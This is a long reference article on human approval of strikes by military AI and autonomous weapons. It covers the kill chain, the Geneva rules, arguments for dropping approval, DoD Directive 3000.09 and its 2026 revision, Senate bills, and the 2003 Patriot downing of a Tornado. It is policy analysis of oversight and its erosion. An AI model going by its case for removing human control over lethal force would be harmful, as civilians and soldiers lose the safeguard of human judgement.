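# The human in the loop in military AI, and what relaxing the principle would change

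## What a human in the loop is, and what would count as relaxing it

In military usage, a human is "in the loop" when a weapon cannot attack until a person approves the attack. The loop is the repeated process of finding a possible target, identifying it, striking it and checking the result. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) describes keeping a person in the loop, or at least watching over it, as a common regulatory response to the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in war. Other writers, including some military officers, think that requiring this approval will lose wars, and that a force willing to relax the requirement would fight in a way its opponents could not match.

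Weapons that attack without approval are much older than this debate. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), counts land mines among them, along with the close-in guns that defend warships and the active protection systems that stop incoming projectiles. Apart from mines, militaries have mostly limited such weapons to targets like missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and with an operator who can stop the weapon. The paper warns that these limits are loosening as militaries invest in swarms, AI for targeting and weapons for a wider range of targets.

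### One strike, three positions for the person

The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result. A common American version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Suppose an army wants to destroy a truck-mounted radar that guides missiles against its aircraft. The truck moves along roads that farmers also use, and an armed drone is circling over the district. For the drone's attack, a person may be in the loop, on the loop (the system attacks by itself while someone watches and can stop it) or out of the loop (after activation, nobody can approve or stop the individual attack). Some writers call the last "off the loop".

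| Step | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find | An analyst sees a vehicle on the video feed and decides to pursue it | Software flags the vehicle and the operator sees the flag | The drone's sensor registers the vehicle and nobody sees it |
| Fix | The analyst checks other intelligence and identifies the radar | Software matches the vehicle to a stored profile; the operator can question the match | The drone matches the vehicle to a stored profile |
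| Track | The operator follows the truck and notes who is near it | Software follows the truck while the operator watches, perhaps with other feeds open | The drone follows the truck |
| Target | A commander weighs the risk to people on the road and picks the weapon and the moment | The system picks the moment, within limits the commander set earlier | The commander did all the weighing before launch |
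| Engage | Nothing happens until a person approves | The drone attacks unless the operator stops it in time | The drone attacks |
| Assess | An analyst studies the footage and decides whether to strike again | The operator reviews the result and may end the mission | People learn the result later, from other sensors, if at all |

People make decisions in every column. Even in the last one, somebody chose the district, the hours and the target profile, and somebody launched the drone, which is why the ICRC holds that the decision to attack is always a human one. The columns differ in how recent and how specific that decision is. A person in the loop decides to strike a particular truck seconds beforehand. When the person is out of the loop, the decision may be hours old and apply to trucks of a certain kind, and the user does not know which object will trigger the strike, or exactly when or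 where.

Real systems also combine features from different columns. Software may find targets and fix their locations while a person still gives approval, so the approver sees only what the earlier steps passed on. This is why Bode objects to loop language, which draws attention to the end of the process and away from stages such as data preparation.

### What approval has to contain

An operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on is formally in the loop. Bode calls such a person "ornamental", someone whose presence reassures outsiders but changes nothing. Approval is a decision only if the person has information, time, competence and the power to refuse.

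In the radar case, information means a view of the truck and its surroundings, how old that view is, and why the software identified a radar. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, argued in 2025 that an operator who does not understand how a system reaches its conclusions may be unable to scrutinise the targets it recommends or correct an error before the strike. Time means enough time to look for evidence that the recommendation is wrong. An officer has six minutes for each target if the software proposes ten an hour, but only thirty-six seconds if it proposes a hundred.

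Competence mostly means knowing how the system fails. The ICRC compares this to using ordinary guided bombs, where the user has to know whether a bomb steers by satellite signal or by laser, because an enemy can fake a satellite signal or hide from a laser behind smoke. The user likewise has to know if a sensor works by day but misreads shapes at dusk. Training doesn't help if the system behaves erratically, so the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) treats both adequate predictability and testing in realistic, variable conditions as essential to meaningful human control.

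The power to refuse depends on both the system's technical design and the institution around it. In a civilian example from *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), a doctor who disputes a diagnostic program's conclusion must be able to change it, and the change must take effect. If the algorithm overrides the correction, the doctor no longer has control. Institutional limits are harder to see from outside. An officer who must explain every refusal but never an approval has a strong reason not to refuse, even with the formal authority to do so.

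Even a person who has all four may defer to the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Bode lists it among the best-documented of the relevant biases and notes that it grows under pressure and stress, which are normal in war. People are also poor at staying alert while a machine does the work. This is a particular problem for the operator on the loop, whose job is to watch for the rare case that needs a veto.

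"Meaningful human control" is the usual name for the demand that the decision really be the person's own. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013. United States policy instead sets a standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not require a person to approve each attack.

### Autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and advisory software

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The ICRC says it does this by comparing sensor readings (heat, shape, speed, a radar signature) with a generalised target profile and applying force when they match. A mine meets this definition, so AI is not required. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, separates autonomy, which is a system's freedom in how it pursues a goal, from intelligence, which is its ability to work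 out the best way to reach one. A mine has no intelligence in this sense, and it attacks without a person's approval.

Setting a weapon's target profile does not by itself put a person in the loop. The *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons, still counts a system as autonomous when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets.

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets, or groups of targets, that a person has selected. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes an American missile designed to carry six submunitions up to 190 miles and release them over a group of vehicles that an operator had picked (CNAS, 2021). Each submunition would then have found its own vehicle within the group. The army never fielded that version, but American forces did use the CBU-105, an air-dropped weapon that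 worked in two stages like this.

The boundary between the two categories depends on what "selected" means. At a United Nations meeting in September 2026, the expert group's chair said that attacking personnel choose the target themselves when they identify a particular formation, but not when the system picks out objects within a category. The same weapon can therefore fall into either category. The United States (2020) raised the example of a missile that can recognise and engage tanks, and asked whether the worry concerns the type of weapon or the way people use it. Such a missile is working semi-autonomously if an operator fires it at a column they have on screen, but it is an autonomous weapon if they fire it into a valley where tanks may turn up later.

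Decision-support systems, which carry no warhead, find, rank or recommend targets and leave the formal decision to a person. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces them to the 1970s, when they ran on hand-built decision trees; newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data. The paper places them in the "OODA loop", the American fighter pilot John Boyd's model of decision-making: observe, orient, decide, act. The software sorts raw intelligence for the first two stages and can rank options for the third. Because a person still gives the order, such a system counts as having a human in the loop, however much of the analysis the software has done. The definitions used to restrict autonomous weapons generally exclude these systems.

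### Three rules of the law of war

Much of the legal debate is about three rules in the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The ICRC also regards them as customary law, binding on states that never joined the protocol, such as the United States.

Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The radar truck is a military objective by its nature. A farm truck becomes one while it carries soldiers to the front and stops being one when they get off. People are even harder to classify. The law protects a soldier who is laying down a rifle to surrender, but the ICRC points out that such a soldier may look much the same to a sensor as one about to shoulder a rifle.

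Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both the expected harm and the anticipated advantage can change. The road past the radar fills with civilians on market day, and destroying the radar brings less military advantage once the air raid it threatened is over.

Precautions in attack are duties of care that apply before an attack. Article 57 of the protocol, which Queguiner examines, requires constant care to spare civilians. It also requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify the target.

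None of these rules mentions a human in the loop, and lawyers disagree about whether they imply one. The ICRC reads them as presupposing human judgement about the specific context, which nobody may delegate to a machine. This reading doesn't require a human to approve every strike. Under it, commanders must assess in advance whether all the strikes a weapon might make would be lawful, over the whole area and period of its activity. In the ICRC's view, they can do so only if the weapon's targets and surroundings are strictly limited. An autonomous weapon aimed at warships in an otherwise empty sea could meet this standard.

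Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, rejects the premise that the analysis Article 57 requires is reserved for people, and argues that machines may one day perform it as well as people do or better. The disagreement is over whether the phrase "those who plan or decide" specifies who must do the analysis or only describes who was able to do it in 1977. No later treaty settles the matter. A Reuters report carried by ThePrint in March 2026 described binding international standards specific to these weapons as virtually non-existent.

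### The argument that relaxation would change war

Two American texts made the case early and plainly. *Letting Go of the Loop* (Heins 2018), a student paper by a US Air Force major at the Naval War College, urged commanders to give up some control to autonomous weapons to keep their country's military advantage. In *AI Will Change War* (2021), John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, the founder of an AI company, wrote of "hyperwar", a word they had used since a 2017 article. It means conflict so automated that the time needed to complete Boyd's loop falls almost to zero and people lose control over most decisions. Their reasoning has four premises, each of which could be true without the others.

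Machines react faster than people. Heins maps the stages of Boyd's loop onto a computer's input, processing and output, and expects computers to complete them with more data and fewer errors. People already have more data than they can use. Some ground stations for remotely piloted aircraft had as many as nine screens, which a NASA specialist thought more likely to cause a mistake than to prevent one. If everything around the approval step speeds up, the person giving approval becomes the slowest part of the process.

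A weapon that waits for approval needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam, hijack or use to locate the aircraft. Heins considers continuous human supervision incompatible with war against an opponent of similar strength, because such an opponent will interfere with radio links. The paper instead proposes mission command, in which a commander states an intent and trusts subordinates to act on it when they cannot ask. It would still allow an emergency abort, for instance through an antenna that can only receive a stop code.

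The third premise is that requiring a person's attention for every attack limits the number of attacks to what the supply of trained people allows. Without that requirement, one operator can direct a great many weapons. Heins cites a 2018 Chinese light show that flew 1,374 coordinated drones, and a price of around $1.5 million for a thousand. Keeping formation in a light show is not evidence that drones can tell a radar from a farm truck. In January 2018, thirteen drones carrying explosives attacked two Russian bases in Syria, and three got through and exploded on the ground. By the paper's calculation, 1,300 drones with the same rate of success would have caused 300 explosions.

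The last argument for dropping the approval step is that a military that keeps it will lose to one that doesn't. Allen and Husain predict that if the United States lags in adopting these technologies, it will decide more slowly, be surprised more often, adapt later and hit less accurately than its opponent. Heins expects the weaker side in a conflict to be the most tempted to automate killing, after which the United States would have to follow or risk defeat. Heins's paper opens with an 1893 battle in what is now Zimbabwe, where 300 colonial police with five machine guns killed some 2,000 Matabele and lost five men. Heins concludes from this that an army that misjudges a new weapon may not get a second chance.

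The first three premises describe what a force gains by dropping approval. The fourth, that this gain is decisive, does not follow from those three alone. It also requires that approval is what holds the force back, rather than flight time, poor intelligence or a shortage of missiles, and that the machine chooses well enough not to waste the added speed and numbers on the wrong targets. The link problem can also be partly solved without giving up the human choice, because a person can select the target and leave only the last part of the flight to onboard software, known as terminal guidance. Heins did not treat the package as all-or-nothing. The paper would begin with defensive weapons, and it recommends supporting an international ban on offensive ones while preparing to use them if the need arises.

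### Six thresholds

Relaxing the principle means removing the human approval or one of the four things that make it meaningful. One of those four can be lost even if no written rule changes. In this reference, a threshold is a point at which a further loss of human control is said to change how war is fought. The list of thresholds and its order are this reference's own. The list runs roughly from the single weapon to the whole war, but a military may cross a later threshold without having crossed an earlier one.

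1. Approval becomes a veto. The person moves from in the loop to on it, with what Bode calls a time-restricted veto. Silence changes its meaning: when the operator is distracted or unsure, the attack now goes ahead.

2. No contact remains after launch. Whatever the person knew at that moment has to hold until impact. Much depends on whether somebody had already picked the target. The ICRC does not class a weapon as autonomous merely because it locks on to a target defined beforehand, but a weapon that searches for its own is a different matter.

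3. Review becomes too short to matter. A person still approves each attack, and on paper nothing has changed. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 feared something of this kind, as Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported.

4. Software sets the pace of a campaign. Here the concern is the sum of the approvals. When a system proposes targets faster than any staff could, commanders may begin to plan around its rate of output, and the question of how many targets the war aim requires can drop out of the discussion.

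5. The machine itself judges context and consequences. Most present systems are data-driven, meaning that they classify or predict from statistical patterns in their training data. A context-aware system would read the same signal differently according to the situation around it, so that a radar truck on a repair yard's trailer would not count as one on duty. A consequence-aware system would estimate what follows from firing, waiting or leaving, and let the estimate affect its choice. That is close to the analysis the three legal rules call for, and a machine that could do it reliably would weaken the main reason for keeping a person there.

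6. Machines shape decisions to escalate, including nuclear ones. Almost everyone accepts a human in the loop here, writes Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, and in 2024 the United States and China jointly declared that AI should not have authority to launch nuclear weapons. The declaration covers the launch. Machines can also influence what happens well before it, as in 1983, when a Soviet early-warning computer detected an apparent American missile launch and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and did not pass it to his superiors. Petrov was right, and had no part in any decision to fire.

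## The American directive on autonomous weapons and its 2026 revision

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the main American policy on weapons that attack without human approval. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023, and President Donald Trump ordered a revision in June 2026. The directive sets procedures for building, testing and authorising autonomous weapons. It bans no type of weapon and does not contain the words "human in the loop", though officials and journalists often cite it as the rule that keeps one there. Relaxing human control would mostly mean loosening those procedures, since the directive does not require a human to approve each attack.

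### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that needs no "further intervention by an operator" after activation. The 2012 version, as quoted at the time by FAS, an American research group, had "human operator". Dropping "human" did not change the meaning, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person. A weapon whose operator can stop it during an attack is still autonomous under this definition, and the directive calls it "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected, so identical weapons can fall into different categories if the military intends to use them differently.

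The directive does not apply to mines, cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions or munitions that a person steers by hand. It also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, which matters a great deal for targeting software.

Its central rule is that the military must design both kinds of weapon so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not define "appropriate". American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level changes with the setting, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, quote Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, which advises American lawmakers. She reads the rule as requiring people to be involved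 in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. On that reading, someone who studies the area and then decides to release the weapon can meet the standard, even if it works alone once released.

The testing duties are more specific. Both kinds of weapon must work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. Attacks must stay within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that can't do this must break off or ask the operator for more input, though one with no radio link can only break off. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and test again after software changes. The controls must show trained operators what the system is doing and how to switch its functions on and off. The directive also requires failures to be rare and limited, but only enough to keep unintended engagements at an "acceptable" level that still allows the mission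 to succeed.

Some autonomous weapons must also pass two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before the military fields them. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon in the first review. In the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials check that the design allows for human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and objects other than the target, and that lawyers have examined it. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the operating environment starts the process over. Research, experiments and early prototypes do not need this approval.

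The exemptions are as important as the review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or ships, vehicles and aircraft with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed craft;
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects.

The exemptions for supervised weapons cover only materiel targets. A supervised weapon that selects people as targets therefore needs the review even if its purpose is defensive.

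In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review. The waiver does not cover the human-judgment standard or the testing duties, which are in other parts of the directive. Congress also requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of granting a waiver, giving its reasons and the waiver's expected length, according to Basumallik and colleagues.

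### Three weapons under the directive

A homing missile, a ship's defensive gun and a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target, then dives into it) show how the categories work.

| Weapon and use | Who selects the target | Category | Senior review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Homing missile fired at an aircraft that the pilot has picked | The pilot | Semi-autonomous | No |
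| Ship's gun in automatic mode, firing at incoming missiles while a sailor can stop it | The gun | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| Loitering munition sent to find and strike any radar of a certain type in an area | The munition | Autonomous | Yes, before development and again before fielding |

The directive's glossary lists "fire and forget" munitions as semi-autonomous, even though it may be impossible to recall them and their seekers may lock on only after launch. To qualify, crews must use tactics that make it likely the seeker will detect only the selected target when it switches on, so the classification depends on procedure as much as on engineering.

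The gun is autonomous because it selects its own targets in automatic mode. It is exempt from the review because it defends a crewed ship against fast attacks by objects. Commanders need specific approval before they use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exemption.

The loitering munition is autonomous because "any radar of this type" is not a selected target. Under the glossary, a general class or a particular model of target is not a "specific target group", but a particular formation of tanks is. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy radars this way since the early 1990s, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. A different operating procedure would change the classification. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive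 said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final call on each target. The drone is semi-autonomous if the military intends to use it only that way, but a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs the review.

The directive doesn't settle whether an operator's selection of a group of targets still holds after the group scatters. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm at a particular formation of tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. An operator selected that formation, but the swarm now has to identify which tanks belonged to it. If it hits the wrong vehicles, the commander's responsibility is also unclear.

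### Why people believe the directive requires a human in the loop

Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, told reporters in January 2023 that it prohibits no particular weapon system (Breaking Defense, 2023). In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) adds that the omission of a human in the loop was intentional. Horowitz takes human judgment to mean an informed human decision before the use of force, for which someone is accountable. Horowitz imagines a missile with an AI seeker, fired where radio links don't work. A commander authorises force and an operator launches the missile, which then searches for a target with nobody able to overrule it. Horowitz counts both the authorisation and the launch as human judgment.

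The same reasoning applies to a future uncrewed aircraft that a commander sends to destroy enemy bombers. An autonomous tank is a harder case because it would meet a much wider range of targets and circumstances. Horowitz expects people to oversee it closely unless AI improves substantially. As a rule of thumb, it is easier to let a weapon choose its targets on a "cleaner" battlefield.

Horowitz blames the confusion on two meanings of "human in the loop." Someone always approves a mission and sends the forces, so there is always a human in the loop for the operation as a whole, but not necessarily for each shot. Nuclear policy adds to the confusion because the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review does promise a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision on using nuclear weapons.

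Rules for particular weapons can also be stricter than the directive. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli 2026), an article by a US Army lawyer, recalls a 2021 briefing on defences against small drones, where the Pentagon explained that the rules of engagement still required a human in the loop. A colonel there said the military lacked the authority to leave the human out. An officer who has worked under such rules could reasonably mistake them for general policy. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told the news outlet NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). This is true only if the loop includes the decision to send the weapon, because a human has not always been in the loop for each individual attack.

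Horowitz reads the directive correctly. But if launching a weapon counts as exercising judgment, the standard alone rules out very little, since somebody launches every weapon. Whether that person knew enough to make a real decision depends on the required testing, training and senior review. Horowitz describes those requirements as a collection of rules that every weapon must already meet, and complains that misreadings of the directive have slowed the adoption of autonomy. Human Rights Watch (2023) judged the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

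### The revision ordered in June 2026

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), dated 5 June 2026, gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. Previously, the Pentagon had to review it only once a decade. Horowitz said in a briefing that this requirement was the reason for the timing of the 2023 reissue (Breaking Defense, 2023). According to Basumallik and colleagues, the yearly review is meant to keep up with the "rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems" and to ensure that adoption respects the chain of command. The memorandum also has clauses on the companies that supply AI models.

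The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. As of 8 December 2026, the January 2023 directive was still the latest public version. Lawmakers may see a revision before the public does, because a 2024 defence act requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change.

Two documents suggest the direction of the revision, though not its wording. The memorandum, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), refers to removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 had already ranked the risk of moving too slowly above that of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users want. A revision could keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and still loosen control considerably, for instance by exempting more weapons from the senior review or shortening the tests.

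Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth in June with this kind of change in mind. He warned that compressed testing or weaker safeguards could cause friendly-fire deaths and kill civilians in countries that host American forces, and that those countries might then withdraw the use of their bases and airspace. He asked whether the Pentagon had considered that an enemy could provoke or exploit such incidents to bring about that withdrawal, and he requested answers by 26 June. Gallego also told NOTUS that taking people out of the kill chain makes killing easier and so makes it easier to go to war. Better testing would not address this concern, which is about political restraint. Horowitz was less worried about the revision because he trusted the military to want weapons that work reliably.

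### Whether targeting software is a weapon

At an American demonstration in 2020, three systems together carried out most of the kill chain. One compiled intelligence about possible targets, another recognised threats and produced coordinates, and a third paired the targets with weapons. DiNapoli notes that the directive governs none of them, because none is a weapon system.

*Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes closing this gap by redefining an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it sits inside a munition or is the software that commands one. The existing definition already depends on what a system does and doesn't mention its physical form. If a program picks the targets and sends drones to strike them, a review of the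 drones alone misses the software that chose the targets.

CSIS wants the United States to build such software faster and to begin experimenting with autonomy in training, arguing that Russia is already learning from its use in battle. Its proposal is unclear about which software the directive would cover. The definition includes only software that attacks without further intervention, yet CSIS writes elsewhere that it would cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". A program that draws up a target list for an officer to approve falls outside the definition but inside the broader description. Under the narrow definition, the directive would still not cover a campaign in which software sets the pace and people approve its proposals too quickly to check them.

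Just Security would keep the current definitions but tighten them. It asks the Pentagon to explain how narrowly a target group must be defined and to decide how to classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation. Much like CSIS, it accepts that autonomy may come to lie more in a network of connected systems than in any single weapon. But CSIS would apply the directive's testing and approval requirements to the software itself, whereas Just Security's clearer wording about weapons could leave the software outside those requirements.

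DiNapoli would go further and apply a single standard, meaningful human control, to all AI used in developing, selecting and engaging targets. DiNapoli rejects loop language because whether a human is in the loop depends on which process the loop describes. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if it is keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. DiNapoli calls control meaningful when a human can still "understand and shape" a system's outcomes. People can do this by designing and testing the system, by operating it or by supervising it, and less involvement at one stage requires more at another. A father lets his own child walk ahead towards a road because he has taught the child to stop, but he hurries to catch a neighbour's child whom he has not taught. Testing a weapon can likewise reduce the supervision it needs in use.

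The United States has long opposed the phrase "meaningful human control", which Horowitz says implies more supervision than many existing precision weapons receive. DiNapoli avoids this objection by not requiring that someone be able to intervene during the attack. Three of the four earlier definitions that the article compares, including the ICRC's, require this. Dropping the requirement makes the standard easier for the Pentagon to accept but removes much of what campaigners wanted from it.

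The trade between stages is the weakest part of the proposal. Even if tests establish that a drone recognises a radar, they can't establish whether farm workers will be standing next to one on a given afternoon. The demand for understanding is more useful. In one of DiNapoli's examples, an analyst asks an AI platform, which the current directive does not cover, for ten priority targets. If the platform's developers do not understand how it produces its answers, the analyst has only the appearance of control, however carefully the request is worded.

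### The bills in Congress

Because the directive is an internal Pentagon policy, a defense secretary can rewrite it. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put much of it into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which would turn it into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a text that keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the existing review, while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft would add several duties:

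- operators must be able to supervise a system and to intervene or end its attack;
- the system must have fail-safes that allow manual control, and must keep records of how it selected targets;
- the Pentagon must collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses;
- neither AI nor autonomy may take part in a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Unlike a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, the draft does not ban AI from nuclear targeting. It gives an important role to the Pentagon's independent test office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds. Basumallik and colleagues add that the draft does not directly address the urgent-need waiver, so it is unclear whether the waiver would survive. The House committee's much thinner version would have given the Pentagon a year to update its policy and required procedures for naming the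 people who authorise, supervise and end each use of force.

The Senate draft follows a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons and takes substantial portions from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Kelly's bill would forbid the Pentagon from fielding a weapon that can select and engage targets without human supervision unless the director of the test office certifies it. Certification would require an independent team to attack the system with jamming, spoofing and other manipulation. Operators would have to stay proficient at identifying targets by hand, and could report doubts about a weapon without fear of reprisal. The bill has no waiver for urgent need, but it protects weapons designed to intercept incoming threats, as long as human supervision remains part of the design.

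Its wording on control is weaker than its title suggests. The Pentagon must make supervision and intervention possible, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". Horowitz's missile, which nobody can contact after launch, could satisfy that wording because its design does not allow intervention. Without those qualifiers, the law would prohibit such weapons rather than merely regulate their testing.

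The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December 2026, combining the bill it reported on 16 June with the one the House passed on 22 July. The House released a version the same day. Neither version was law at that date, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) described the matter as still unsettled. The provisions above come from the June drafts, which negotiators could change or drop.

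### The Autonomous Warfare Command

While the rules were under revision, the Pentagon began building an organisation to use these weapons in large numbers. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). The Pentagon already had a Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which buys and develops drones. CSIS reports that the group started in late 2025 with $225 million and that its budget request for fiscal year 2027 was about $54 billion.

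Vincent (2026) obtained the command's schedule, dated 30 November, and reported it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The planning team was to consult Congress on the command's powers by 31 December 2026 and nominate the first permanent commander by 7 January 2027. The command should reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission is to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" quickly and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheap drones.

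Directive 3000.09 applies to every combatant command, so it would bind this one too. But a force with many drones and a limited number of operators has a practical reason to want fewer approvals per attack, whatever the directive permits. Setting up a new combatant command requires legislation. The planners wrote that if Congress does not pass it, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

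## Air defence against attacks too fast for people to approve each shot

Air defence was the first area in which militaries gave up approving each shot, and the change met the least argument there. An incoming missile may leave less than a minute to respond, and a person who has to study every radar track before every launch can take that long over the first one. The usual solution is to let the weapon fire by itself while a crew watches and can stop it. This crosses the first threshold, from approval to veto. Directive 3000.09 exempts many supervised defences of this kind from its senior review. American crews crossed this threshold in combat in 1991. In 2003 they shot down two friendly aircraft, and the inquiries that followed produced an unusually full record of how a veto can fail.

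### How an automatic defence fires

Phalanx, a gun that many navies use as a ship's last defence, has its own radar and computer. The radar searches the sky, the computer checks whether an object's speed and course make it a threat, and the gun fires if they do. The radar then tracks the target and the bullets so the computer can correct the aim. A land version called C-RAM shoots at rockets and mortar shells and has protected many American forward bases, according to Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War*. The crew decides when to allow automatic fire and can order the gun to hold, but has little time to do so once a missile is seconds away.

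Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, covers a much larger area. It turns radar returns into tracks, which record each object's position, speed and height. Crews can write rules in advance for certain kinds of object, such as those that are flying fast and low towards the ship and do not identify themselves as friendly. In its most automatic setting, Aegis fires on any object whose track meets the rules unless someone stops it. The crew therefore makes much of the decision to fire earlier, when it writes the rules.

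Patriot is the US Army's main missile defence system. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, describes its two modes. In both, the radar detects an object, the software classifies it, and the crew can add what they know from other sources. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system launches unless an operator halts it. The operator can abort a missile in flight in either mode. Automatic mode otherwise gives the crew few ways to influence an engagement, and Hawley calls it mostly all-or-none.

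Engineers adapted that mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace where objects are much easier to confuse. The Army fielded Patriot in 1984 and told crews not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles move too fast for semi-automatic mode, so crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. Scientists later disputed how many Scuds Patriot had stopped. After the war, the Army was convinced that the system worked, and Hawley's 1992 warnings about automatic mode had no effect.

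### The British Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado began its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the crew saw the symbol for one coming directly at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. With about one minute to decide, they fired in self-defence and killed the jet's two airmen.

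The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, lists several failures that had to coincide:

- The classification criteria were very broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world and not just those Iraq was known to have. A descending jet met them.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display.
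- Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted identification code, but the battery did not have the codes loaded.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.

The inquiry calls the last of these "autonomous" operation, meaning that a battery is working on its own, not that a weapon selects its own targets.

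The inquiry also found that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew had been taught to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training spent little time on false alarms. Waiting also seems risky to a crew who believe that a missile is heading for their radar.

The American investigation put more weight on the aircraft's faulty equipment. It concluded that the missile crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules of engagement (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but counted the rules among the causes.

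Hawley blames both 2003 shootings on the way the Army had come to use automatic mode. But in the British account the crew launched the missile at the Tornado, which suggests that a person approved that shot. If so, requiring approval would not have saved the aircraft, because the person approving had only the machine's classification and a missing reply to go on.

### The American F/A-18

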